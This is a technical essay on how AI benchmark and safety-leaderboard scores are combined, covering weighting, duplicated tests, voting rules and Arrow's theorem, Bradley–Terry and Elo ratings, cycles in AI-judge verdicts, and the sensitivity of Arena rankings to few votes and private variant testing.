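People often read a weight as the importance of a measure. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) show in *Ratings and rankings* why this can be badly wrong. In their example, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. Suppose the three scores are uncorrelated, but publication scores have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1 each. Publications then account for 7/9 of the variance in the total, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (The paper gives 1/63 for the last two, but this must be a slip, because the three shares have to add up to 1.) Staff who teach well gain little from it, because the teaching scores are close together.

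The dean could fix this by standardising the scores, but correlation would cause the same problem. Suppose all three variances are 1, and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.66 for teaching, 0.66 for administration and only 0.23 for publications. Teaching and administration scores tend to rise and fall together, so their combined effect largely determines who ranks first.

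Paruolo and colleagues measure influence by the "main effect", the fraction by which the variance of the composite would fall, on average, if one measure were held fixed. When the relationship is linear, this equals the squared correlation between the measure and the composite. In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% and a main effect of 0.20, while the opinion of recruiters had a weight of 10% and a main effect of 0.54.

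The team also calculated which weights would give each measure its intended influence. For most of the six rankings they studied, at least one measure would have needed a negative weight.

The mismatch is even larger in aiXamine. All nine measures have the same weight, but among the top 20 models the squared correlation with the overall score, calculated from the published table, is 0.45 for fairness, 0.32 for hallucination and only 0.02 for jailbreak resistance. The overall score is therefore almost no help in predicting how easy a model is to jailbreak. This is surprising, since jailbreak resistance varies more than any other measure, from 47 to 99.5, but the models that resist jailbreaks best tend to do badly on privacy, so the two largely cancel out.

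These figures could be quite different in another pool of models. They also don't change how the score trades one category against another. A developer who raises jailbreak resistance by nine points still gains one point overall, the same as for fairness. The weight determines how much an improvement adds to the overall score, while the main effect describes which differences between models produced the current ranking. The OECD handbook makes the same distinction when it says that the weights in arithmetic and geometric means are trade-offs and not measures of importance.

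### Duplicated tests

Correlation becomes a more serious problem when two measures capture essentially the same thing. In Pal's composite, the attack success rate with templates and the increase that the templates cause have a correlation of 0.996. Most models rarely comply with the plain requests, so the increase is nearly equal to the rate with templates. Attack success therefore makes up half of a score that seems to have four equal parts. Pal acknowledges that the composite counts it twice.

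A high correlation between two measures doesn't always mean that a tester should remove one. The OECD handbook gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, both of which measure how well firms use technology. Their correlation was 0.88, but someone could still argue that they capture different things and that both deserve full weight. A tester can use correlations to find possible duplicates, but still has to judge whether the two measure the same thing.

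Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) turn that judgement into weights in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. The tester decides how far apart any two tests are, with near-duplicates close together, and places the tests in a space accordingly. The method draws a ball of fixed radius around each test. Each point inside at least one ball counts once, divided equally among the tests whose balls contain it. A test's weight is its share of the total.

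For example, three tests might lie on a line at positions 0, 10 and 10.5, with a radius of 1. The first test shares no votes and gets 44% of the weight. The other two have overlapping balls and get 28% each. If those two were exact copies, they would get 25% each and together count as one test. If they were at least two units apart, all three tests would get a third. Equal weighting would always give each test a third, so anyone could double the influence of a favourite test by adding a copy.

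The weights change smoothly as tests move, every test gets some weight, and near-identical tests get nearly identical weights. Adding a near-copy of one test barely changes the weights of distant tests.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer consider a stronger rule, under which a group of near-copies would together always keep the weight of the test they replaced. They show that it conflicts with treating near-copies alike. Suppose a test with half the total weight splits into two close versions, and one of those then splits into two even closer ones. Applying the rule at each split gives weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. But all three tests are nearly identical, so treating them alike requires about 1/6 each.

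The weights depend on the distances between tests, which the method doesn't supply. A tester who considers two privacy tests close together will give privacy less weight than one who considers them far apart.

#### When models report different tests

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, estimate the distances from written descriptions of the benchmarks. They use a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, and they measure how similar the lists are. If k(i, j) is the similarity of benchmarks i and j, which is 1 for identical descriptions and close to 0 for unrelated ones, the weight of benchmark i is proportional to

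1 / (k(i, 1) + k(i, 2) + … + k(i, n)).

The sum includes the benchmark's similarity to itself, so a benchmark unlike any other has a sum of about 1. Each of five identical benchmarks has a sum of at least 5 and gets at most a fifth of the weight of a benchmark unlike any other.

Lin and Lin tested this on 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They fitted one ability level to each model, added four exact copies of a benchmark, fitted the levels again and counted how many places each model moved. They did this for eight benchmarks in turn. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places when all benchmarks had equal weight, 0.63 places with the new weights, and 5.9 places with plain averaging of standardised scores. One model still moved 44 places with the new weights.

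The new weights lost their advantage when few models had scores on the copies. When each copy covered only a quarter of the models scored on the original, the average shift was 0.68 places with equal weights and 0.76 with the new ones. The new weights give the original and its four copies each a fifth of the weight that the original had alone. A model scored on all five keeps the full weight for that skill, but a model scored only on the original keeps a fifth of it. The correction for duplicates therefore makes the benchmark count too little for that model.

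This is a serious limitation for published scores, because developers choose which benchmarks to report. Lin and Lin's data contain only about 10% of the possible scores. To address this, they calculate the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has scores on. With a quarter of the models covered, this reduced the average shift to 0.15 places.

The new weights made rankings harder to manipulate but not clearly more accurate. When Lin and Lin predicted how models would rank on groups of benchmarks they had left out, the new weights did about as well as equal ones. Benchmarks with similar descriptions may also measure different things, so the method can reduce the weight of a test that provides new information.

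## Combining rankings by voting rules

An average adds up the sizes of the gaps between models, so it needs one scale for all the measures. Voting rules don't. They treat each measure as a voter and each model as a candidate, and they use only the order in which each measure ranks the models. These are the votes for the three models in the opening example:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
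| Jailbreak resistance | A | B | C |
| Privacy | C | A | B |
| Harmless requests answered | C | A | B |

### Majority, Borda and Kemeny

Pairwise majority ranks one model above another if more measures put it ahead than behind. All three measures rank A above B, and two of the three rank C above both A and B, so the order is C, A, B.

The Borda count gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each measure. A gets two points for jailbreak resistance and one for each of the other measures. C gets none for jailbreak resistance and two for each of the others. A and C tie with four points each, and B has one.

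Mean win rate is the same total divided by the number of contests. Each model here has six contests, against two rivals on three measures, so A and C both win 67% and B wins 17%. The divisor is the same for every model, so the two rules always agree on the order if no measure contains ties. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs HELM, reports mean scores instead on some newer HELM leaderboards, including *HELM Arabic* (2025).

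The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the fewest contradictions, counting one each time a measure orders a pair of models the other way. The ranking C, A, B contradicts jailbreak resistance on two pairs and the other measures on none, for a total of two. The total is three for A, C, B and four for A, B, C, so C, A, B wins. If pairwise majorities produce a ranking without ties, it is always the Kemeny ranking. Otherwise the Kemeny ranking can be hard to find, because 20 models have more than two quintillion possible orders and no known method is fast in every case.

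Borda puts A level with C only because the table includes B, which nobody would choose because A beats it on every measure. Without B, C would beat A by two points to one. B adds three points to A's total but only two to C's, because B beats C on jailbreak resistance.

### Condorcet cycles

Pairwise majority doesn't always produce a ranking, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

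Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from HELM's results on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, three metrics ranked three older models like this:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
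| Answer length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever model we put first, another model beats it on two of the three metrics.

The team found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every combination of three of the six metrics and three models. With 22 models, that makes up to 30,800 combinations per subject. A single cycle was enough for a subject to count, so the result doesn't mean that most comparisons are circular.

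Safety measures can produce cycles too. In aiXamine's table of 20 models, GPT-5 beats Gemini 3 on five of the nine measures, Gemini 3 beats gpt-oss-120B on five, and gpt-oss-120B beats GPT-5 on five. The other rules don't separate these three models either, since Borda gives each of them nine points and three rankings tie under the Kemeny rule. But the cycle depends on gpt-oss-120B's lead of only 0.4 points over GPT-5 on code security. If that lead were reversed, GPT-5 would beat both other models.

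### How a new model can reorder the old ones

Borda and mean win rate always produce a ranking, but adding a model can change the order of those already there. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, illustrate this with three models and nine tasks, and then add a fourth model:

| Tasks | Order of three models | Order with model 4 |
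|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, models 1 and 2 tie on ten Borda points and model 3 has seven. Model 1 then beats model 4 on six tasks, which brings it to 16 points, while model 2 beats model 4 on all nine and reaches 19. The tie is broken in favour of model 2, although no task has changed its mind about the first three models. (The paper prints model 1's new win rate as 17/36, but the correct figure is 16/36. Four models share six points per task, or 54 in total, and 17 would bring the sum to 55. Model 2 leads either way.)

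On every task, model 4 ranks directly below model 2, as a slightly weaker version of the same model would. A developer can therefore gain by submitting such a version, because the original gets an extra point on every task, while a rival gets one only on the tasks where it beats the weaker version.

The Kemeny ranking of the first three models is 1, 2, 3, and adding model 4 doesn't change their order. But the Kemeny rule has the same weakness. Model 3 ranks above model 1 on five of the nine tasks, so it would come first if they were the only two models, and adding model 2 reverses their order.

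Gordienko and colleagues looked for such reversals in the MMLU data. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one more. On world history, they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. At least one pair among the original 15 switched order in 44 of the 57 subjects.

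In aiXamine's table, first place changes in the same way. If we rank the 20 models by mean win rate and count ties as half a win, GPT-5 comes first with 72.2% and Gemma4-31B second with 71.1%. If we leave out gpt-oss-20B and Grok 4.1, which are tenth and thirteenth on the leaderboard, Gemma4-31B comes first with 72.2% and GPT-5 second with 71.6%.

Mean win rate does make it harder for a developer to take first place by including a benchmark's tasks in a model's training data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks this would take. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the median model would need 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under a plain average and 12 under pairwise majority. The calculation keeps the set of competing models fixed, so it doesn't cover developers who submit weaker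 copies of their own models.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for combining rankings has some defect of this kind. If there are at least three models and two measures, no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result ranks every pair of models, possibly as tied, and contains no cycles.
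- Weak Pareto: if every measure ranks A above B, so does the leaderboard.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B depends only on how each measure orders those two, so adding or removing another model can't change it.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single measure whose preferences the leaderboard always follows, whatever the other measures prefer.

Each way of ordering models gives up at least one condition:

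| Rule | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Ranking by one measure alone | Non-dictatorship |
| Alphabetical order | Weak Pareto |
| Pairwise majority | Social ordering, because it allows cycles |
| Borda and mean win rate | Independence |
| Kemeny | Independence |
| Dominance | Social ordering, because it leaves pairs unranked |

Dominance meets the other four conditions, so all it gives up is the requirement to rank every pair.

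Majority cycles illustrate part of Arrow's theorem. Some rules follow the majority whenever the table contains only two models. If majorities among three models form a cycle, any ranking of the three must disagree with the majority on at least one pair. When the third model is removed, such a rule follows the majority on that pair, so the pair's order changes and independence fails. Arrow's theorem also covers rules that ignore majorities.

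### Why averages are different

Arrow's theorem doesn't directly cover averaged scores, because it applies to rules that use only rankings, and an average also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores. A model's average doesn't depend on which other models are in the table, so adding a new model can't reverse the order of two others unless the tester rescales the scores using the best and worst models' scores.

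Averaging scores makes sense only if points on different measures are comparable. C has a higher average than A, but A would have the higher average if the tester had scored jailbreak resistance from 0 to 150 instead of 0 to 100. This change of scale wouldn't affect how the models rank on any measure, so we can't use the rankings to decide which scale is right.

Zhang and Hardt also point out that a task with unusually widely spread scores can dominate an average, making it nearly a dictator. Ranking models by their worst scores avoids comparing the sizes of gaps, but it requires comparing levels across tasks, so it must make sense to say that a 62 for harmless requests is worse than a 70 for privacy.

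Voting rules need neither kind of comparison, but they treat a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 30. In aiXamine, Claude-4.5 scores 98.5 on jailbreak resistance but ranks sixth, because five Qwen3.5 models score between 98.6 and 99.5. It ranks last on adversarial robustness, one point behind GPT-4o. Its average score of 80.0 is level with the third-placed model's, but it ranks eighth by mean win rate.

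### Diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem shows that every rule fails for some combination of rankings, but not how often this happens in practice. For example, if all the tasks rank the models in the same order, adding a new model cannot change the order of the others under Borda. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured how diversity and stability were related in 18 benchmarks of language and image models. Seven benchmarks averaged scores and eleven used mean win rate.

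They measured diversity by how much the tasks disagreed, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for random ones. To test stability under mean win rate, they took the top fifth of the models and used a search algorithm to find which of the others would change their order most if added. Adding models doesn't affect average scores, so for benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some correct answers in each task with random ones. This moves the models' scores on a task closer together but, on average, doesn't change which model is ahead.

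More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that switched order was 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for mean win rate. The random answers could reverse 54% of pairs in the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, and 11% in GLUE, which had a diversity of 0.16. In over half of the mean-win-rate benchmarks, adding models could move some model by at least half the length of the list.

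These are worst cases, since the algorithm searched for the most disruptive change. The result for averages is also less surprising than it seems, because the procedure could replace about 99% of a task's answers, which almost removes the task from the average. This is much like changing the weights, and weights matter more when tasks disagree. The result for mean win rate is more worrying, because new models join leaderboards all the time.

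In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) started with two of the 30 entries on GLUE's leaderboard and added the others one at a time, in random order rather than searching for the worst case. Under Borda, new arrivals changed the existing order about eight times per run. Copeland's rule, which scores a model by how many rivals it beats minus how many beat it, reduced this to about three times but produced more ties.

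The choice of rule also changed the human baseline's rank on GLUE. The baseline was 15th by average score but second under plurality, which counts only first places, because people had the best score on several tasks.

Whether a voting rule suits a benchmark depends partly on why its tasks rank models differently. According to *ArrowFlow* (2026), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2005 that Borda and Kemeny can each be seen as finding the most likely true ranking, under different assumptions about random errors. That is a good reason to use them if the tasks are noisy tests of one ability, but a much weaker reason for safety measures, because jailbreak resistance and privacy may rank models differently even when both are measured perfectly.

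### When majorities do produce a ranking

One way around Arrow's theorem is to give up universal domain. Real measures don't produce every possible combination of rankings, and a rule has to work only for those that occur. Gordienko and colleagues use three conditions under which pairwise majority produces a ranking and also meets Arrow's remaining conditions:

- Single-peaked: we can place the models along a line so that each measure has a favourite, and likes models less the further they are from it on either side.
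- Group-separable: we can split any three or more of the models into two groups so that each measure ranks one group entirely above the other. Measures may disagree about which group is better.
- Distance-restricted: any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The first two also require an odd number of measures.

With three models, rankings are single-peaked if at least one model never comes last. The formal logic example fails this test, since each model comes last once. On questions about human ageing, each of three metrics ranks a different model first, but GPT-4-0613 never comes last. We can therefore put it in the middle of the line, and it beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

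This works in general because, when the measures are sorted by where their top models are on the line, the middle measure's top model beats every other model. The middle measure ranks it above any model to its right, and so does every measure whose top model is at the same point or further left. Together these measures are a majority. The same argument works for models to its left. Removing the winner and repeating the argument gives second place, and so on down the list.

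The team tested 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 combinations of metrics on each MMLU subject, for a total of 198,702 cases. Majority voting produced a ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

This figure is probably too optimistic for safety measures. Four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy that differed only in how strictly they compared an answer with the correct one. The results depended heavily on how many of them were included:

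| Metrics | Cases in which majorities produced a ranking |
|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 80.84% |

Two accuracy metrics usually agree, so together they outvote the efficiency metric. Cycles are then rare mainly because the efficiency metric has little influence. The combination with only one accuracy metric is a better guide to safety leaderboards, whose measures have less in common.

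Cycles also become more likely as the number of models grows. Majority voting over three metrics produced a ranking in 98.3% of cases with three models and 80.0% with nine. For random rankings, the figures are 94.4% and 14.2%, so the real metrics agreed far more than chance would predict.

A ranking of this kind can also depend on which questions the benchmark includes. When the team resampled the questions and recalculated accuracy, time and length, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%. The three conditions also apply only within each subject. Combining the rankings from 57 subjects into one leaderboard is a second vote, and the conditions don't guarantee that this vote will avoid the same problems.

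#### A shortlist instead of a ranking

If majorities don't produce a full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, they suggest a shortlist called the Smith set, the smallest group of models in which every member beats every model outside the group. Users can then choose from the shortlist according to their own priorities, such as accuracy.

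They tried this on the OpenML results for seven classifiers from the GSD-front experiment. Majorities produced a full ranking on 40 of the 80 data sets. On another 21, there was no full ranking, but one classifier beat all the others. On 18 of the remaining 19, the Smith set excluded at least one classifier.

The Smith set is much less useful for aiXamine's top 20. GPT-5 beats 18 of the other 19 models and loses only to gpt-oss-120B. But seven models beat gpt-oss-120B, others beat at least one of those seven, and so on until only Qwen3.5-4B is left out. The Smith set contains the same 19 models as the Pareto front. It is also very sensitive to small changes in scores. If GPT-5 scored half a point higher on code security, it would also beat gpt-oss-120B and be the only model in the set.

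## Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings from pairwise contests

People or an AI judge decide which of two models did better, and pairwise ratings turn these verdicts into one strength score per model. Unlike the voting rules, this method doesn't need each measure to rank all the models.

Most leaderboards of this kind use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If θᵢ and θⱼ are the strengths of models i and j, then

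P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same formula on a different scale. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) gives it as

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning, and one unit of θ equals about 174 points. Both formulas use only rating differences, so someone has to choose a starting point. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, fixed one Mixtral model at 1,114.

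### Fitting the strengths

The usual method chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Suppose each measure in the opening example is one contest. A beats B three times out of three, and C beats both A and B two times out of three. The fit then works as follows:

1. Give all three models the same strength. Each has six contests, so the formula predicts three wins for each.
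2. Compare this with the results. A and C won four contests each, and B won one.
3. Raise the strengths of A and C, lower B's, and predict again.
4. Repeat until every model's predicted total equals its actual total.
5. Convert the strengths to the Elo scale.

A and C end up with equal ratings, 280 points above B. The totals now match, but the results for each pair do not:

| Contest | Actual wins | Predicted wins |
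|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 of 3 | 2.5 |
| C against B | 2 of 3 | 2.5 |
| C against A | 2 of 3 | 1.5 |

A dominates B and C does not, yet both have the same lead over B.

If every pair meets equally often, Bradley–Terry strength gives the same order as number of wins, and therefore the same order as the Borda count and mean win rate. Bradley–Terry is more useful when some pairs meet often and others rarely, because a win against a strong opponent then counts for more than a win against a weak one.

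A Bradley–Terry fit also ranks models that nobody has compared. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, give an example from Arena's votes on creative writing in Italian. Users preferred a version of Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an Amazon Nova model, but nobody compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The fit still ranked all four, with Llama first and o3 second.

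Elo's original method instead updates the ratings after each contest. The winner gains a fixed constant times the gap between the actual and predicted results, and the loser loses the same amount. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that these running scores never converge to the true strengths, while ratings fitted to all the contests together do, if true strengths exist. Arena first used Elo's running scores and later switched to fitting all the contests together.

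### What one strength per model assumes

Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If one model beats a second at odds of 3 to 1, and the second beats a third at 3 to 1, the first must beat the third at 9 to 1. The formula therefore cannot represent a Condorcet cycle, in which the third model would usually beat the first.

Suppose each pair of models meets 100 times, and X beats Y in 90 contests, Y beats Z in 90, and Z beats X in 90. Each model wins 100 of its 200 contests, 90 against one rival and 10 against the other. Equal ratings predict exactly these totals, so all three models get the same rating and the formula predicts 50% for every contest. Someone who saw only the ratings would conclude that the models are interchangeable, even though every contest has a clear favourite.

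The ratings become less accurate if we add an exact copy of Y that ties with the original. X now has two opponents that it usually beats, and Z has two that it usually loses to. The fitted ratings put X 144 points above Z and predict that X will win 70% of their contests, but Z actually wins 90%.

This kind of error can occur without a cycle. Suppose U beats both V and W in 51% of contests, while V beats W in 99%. V wins more contests in total and gets the higher rating, even though U beats every rival.

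Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that one score per answer can represent majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that, in a fairly general model of how at least three people rank answers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. They study how answers are scored during training, where the possible answers are practically endless. We can infer less about leaderboards from the second result because leaderboards have far fewer competitors.

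### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

Many leaderboards use a language model as the judge to save money, and these judges sometimes produce cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a cycle rate of 2.0% for one set of GPT-4o verdicts, and finds that GPT-4o was more consistent than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the judge to reason before comparing two answers made it more accurate but also produced more cycles.

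Scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores removes cycles, because numbers can always be ordered. The results are consistent even if the judge would have been inconsistent when comparing the answers directly.

A low rate of cycles can still affect rankings that compare every model with a single baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies this problem in AlpacaEval, which uses a single baseline, and recommends tournaments in which models are also compared with each other. In the example above, Z looks far better than Y if X is the baseline, even though Y beats Z in 90% of their contests. A tournament would reveal the cycle, but Bradley–Terry ratings fitted to its results would not show it.

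Inconsistent verdicts could be random errors around one true order. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this by asking seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes and people in moral dilemmas. If a single score per item plus random noise explained the choices, a model that usually chose A over B and B over C would choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. All seven models broke this rule by more than noise could explain. For example, gpt-oss-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

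Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry orders, which often predicted new choices better than a single order. Describing gpt-oss-20B's choices on the moral dilemmas took the equivalent of about four orders. Gemma 4 31B's choices took one order on the dilemmas and more than one only on jokes, so the number depends on the judge and the question.

### Disagreement among Arena's voters

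Moondra and colleagues similarly argue that Arena's global ranking is largely misleading because it mixes groups of users who disagree with each other. They analysed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and prompts in 116 languages.

Part of the paper's evidence is that most votes cancel, meaning that a vote for one model over another is offset by a vote the other way on the same pair. The share of decisive votes that cancel is "nearly two-thirds" in the abstract but 72.28% in the body of the paper. Even the higher figure is less bad than it sounds, because it means the more popular model in each pair won about 64% of the votes on average. And if two models were equally good and everyone voted at random, almost all the votes would cancel without any conflict between groups.

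They also note that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena's website in May 2026, which they translate into a 0.53 chance that the first model beats the fiftieth. That figure is too low. They define the scale so that 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, but their conversion table uses powers of e instead of powers of 10:

| Difference in rating | Win chance, standard Elo | Win chance, Moondra and colleagues |
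|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

A 57% chance of winning is still a small advantage, so a user who picked the fiftieth model would often be just as happy. But the advantage can be detected, even though the paper calls the models "statistically indistinguishable". About 400 direct votes would usually be enough to detect a 57% chance, and about 2,000 to detect 53%.

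#### Language groups and portfolios

Differences between languages are stronger evidence of conflict. Grok 4 came third in the global ranking but last of the 52 models for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. Each of the global top five moved by an average of 5 to 14 places between language families. Rankings for a language or language family also had much wider gaps between models than rankings from random groups of votes.

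Some of this is probably noise. Moondra and colleagues fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, which is less than one vote per model. In a group that small, a model that happens to win all its contests gets an extreme rating.

Their alternative to a single ranking is a portfolio, a small set of rankings chosen so that at least one covers each vote, meaning it gives the actual winner at least a certain chance of winning. With a threshold of 65%, the global ranking covers 21% of votes, while five rankings chosen from 389 cover over 96%.

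This is much weaker evidence for five groups of users than it seems, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it. Five random rankings, with gaps so large that each predicts nearly every contest with over 65% confidence, would each cover about half the votes and together cover about 1 − (1/2)^5, or 97%. Two such rankings would cover nearly every vote if one were the reverse of the other. The global ranking does badly partly because its forecasts are less confident. If the better model wins 60% of the time, an accurate forecast is 60%, which is below the 65% threshold and so covers no votes.

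Moondra and colleagues also measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings. A fairer test would be to choose the ranking by the prompt's language and then use it to predict new votes.

They apply the same idea to choosing models. A model covers a vote if it has an estimated chance of at least 80% of being as good as the winning answer. The top six models in the global ranking cover 21% of votes, while six models chosen to complement each other cover 39% or 61%, depending on the selection method. These estimates rely on the same 389 rankings, so the exact figures are doubtful. Choosing complementary models is still sensible, because the top six may all suit the same users, and three of them were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

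### How few votes can change first place

Even if all voters had the same tastes, first place could depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the strengths to check the result.

Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. (The paper contradicts itself about which was originally first.) In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other, so neither vote compared the top two directly. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because a vote changes a model's estimated strength in proportion to how far the result was from the prediction. A loss to an opponent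 that was almost certain to lose counts almost twice as much as a loss to an equal.

These are worst cases, and removing two random votes would almost never change the order. In the same test, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team, so the problem isn't specific to AI. The result shows that the top two models were practically tied.

Rankings with larger gaps between models were harder to change. On MT-bench, where experts compared six models on 80 carefully designed questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Using AI judges instead of people made no consistent difference to how easily rankings changed.

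### Private testing and Arena's reply

Developers can also influence which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them.

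Arena replied that the margins of error on these two scores overlap. They do, but a developer who can choose the higher score benefits from that kind of error. The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical response, Arena objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

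Arena's figure is plausible for identical variants. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high on average. But real variants differ. Two versions of another model from the same team scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. New votes remove the part of such a gap due to luck, but not the part due to choosing the variant voters like best.

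Llama 4 is an example of tuning for voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In The Decoder's report on the dispute, Arena calls it "a positive thing" if testing helps models satisfy millions of people. That is reasonable for a leaderboard of preferences, but a high rating may then reflect tuning to voters' tastes rather than general quality.

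Arena has since changed its rules and its method. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several private variants, but a score from private testing is preliminary until the public version has collected enough new votes. The current fitting code, released when the company was named LMArena, can adjust for an answer's style and gives more weight to models with fewer contests. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more adjustments from May 2026, one for voters who favour the answer on the left and one for models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena also publishes a range of possible ranks beside each position. These changes make the estimated strengths more accurate, but each model still has only one strength per leaderboard.

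### A case where one strength fits

Sometimes one number per model is enough. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked four models to propose research ideas that an experiment could refute, based on 200 groups of papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared every pair of proposals twice, in both orders. For 950 of the 1,200 pairs, it chose the same winner both times. For the other 250, it chose different winners or called a tie at least once.

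Each model beat every model below it, and the order was the same in all 10,000 random resamples of the comparisons. The published strengths also predict the results of individual pairs well, if we count each unstable comparison as half a win for both models:

| Pair | Actual win rate of the first model | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 against GLM-5 | 87% | 88% |
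| GPT-5.2 against DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 against GLM-5 | 81% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 against DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 88% |
| GLM-5 against DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62% | 63% |

Pairwise contests don't always produce cycles, and Bradley–Terry can describe the results almost perfectly. A second AI judge, from a different developer, produced the same order.

The evidence is strongest for two tiers, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 above the other two models. If every unstable comparison had gone the least favourable way, the tiers would have stayed the same, but the order within them could have changed. Three human annotators judged a sample of the proposals, and the four models' win rates were 81%, 78%, 23% and 21%. The study had only four competitors and one kind of task, so a clear order was more likely than on a leaderboard that combines jailbreak resistance with privacy.

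### Ratings that allow for cycles

David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed two ways to deal with cycles in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). Multidimensional Elo keeps the strength θ and adds at least two more numbers per model, x and y, to describe its style of play. In the simplest version, the difference in strength θᵢ − θⱼ becomes

θᵢ − θⱼ + xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.

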